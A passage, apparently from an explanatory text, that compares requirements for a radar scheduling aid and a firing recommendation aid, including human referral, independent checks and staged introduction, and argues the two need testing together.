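| Confidence | Needs to rank contacts in roughly the right order | Must be calibrated to the current base rate |
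| Doubtful cases | Looks again without asking | Refers them to a person, with a deadline |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Uses a standard search pattern | Makes no firing recommendation and alerts the crew |
| Independent check | Limits the time a sector goes unsearched | Uses a separate source and can block a shot |
| Fallback | Fixed schedule | Tracks and displays contacts without recommending |
| Introduction | Silent trial, then acts within limits | Silent trial, then a long advisory stage |

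The two aids still need testing together, because the radar aid controls how much evidence the firing aid receives. If the radar aid repeatedly neglects a friendly jet, the firing aid may have to judge that jet from a few poor detections. The scheduling error then no longer disappears with the next cycle, so the radar aid needs a much lower error rate than 1 in 144.
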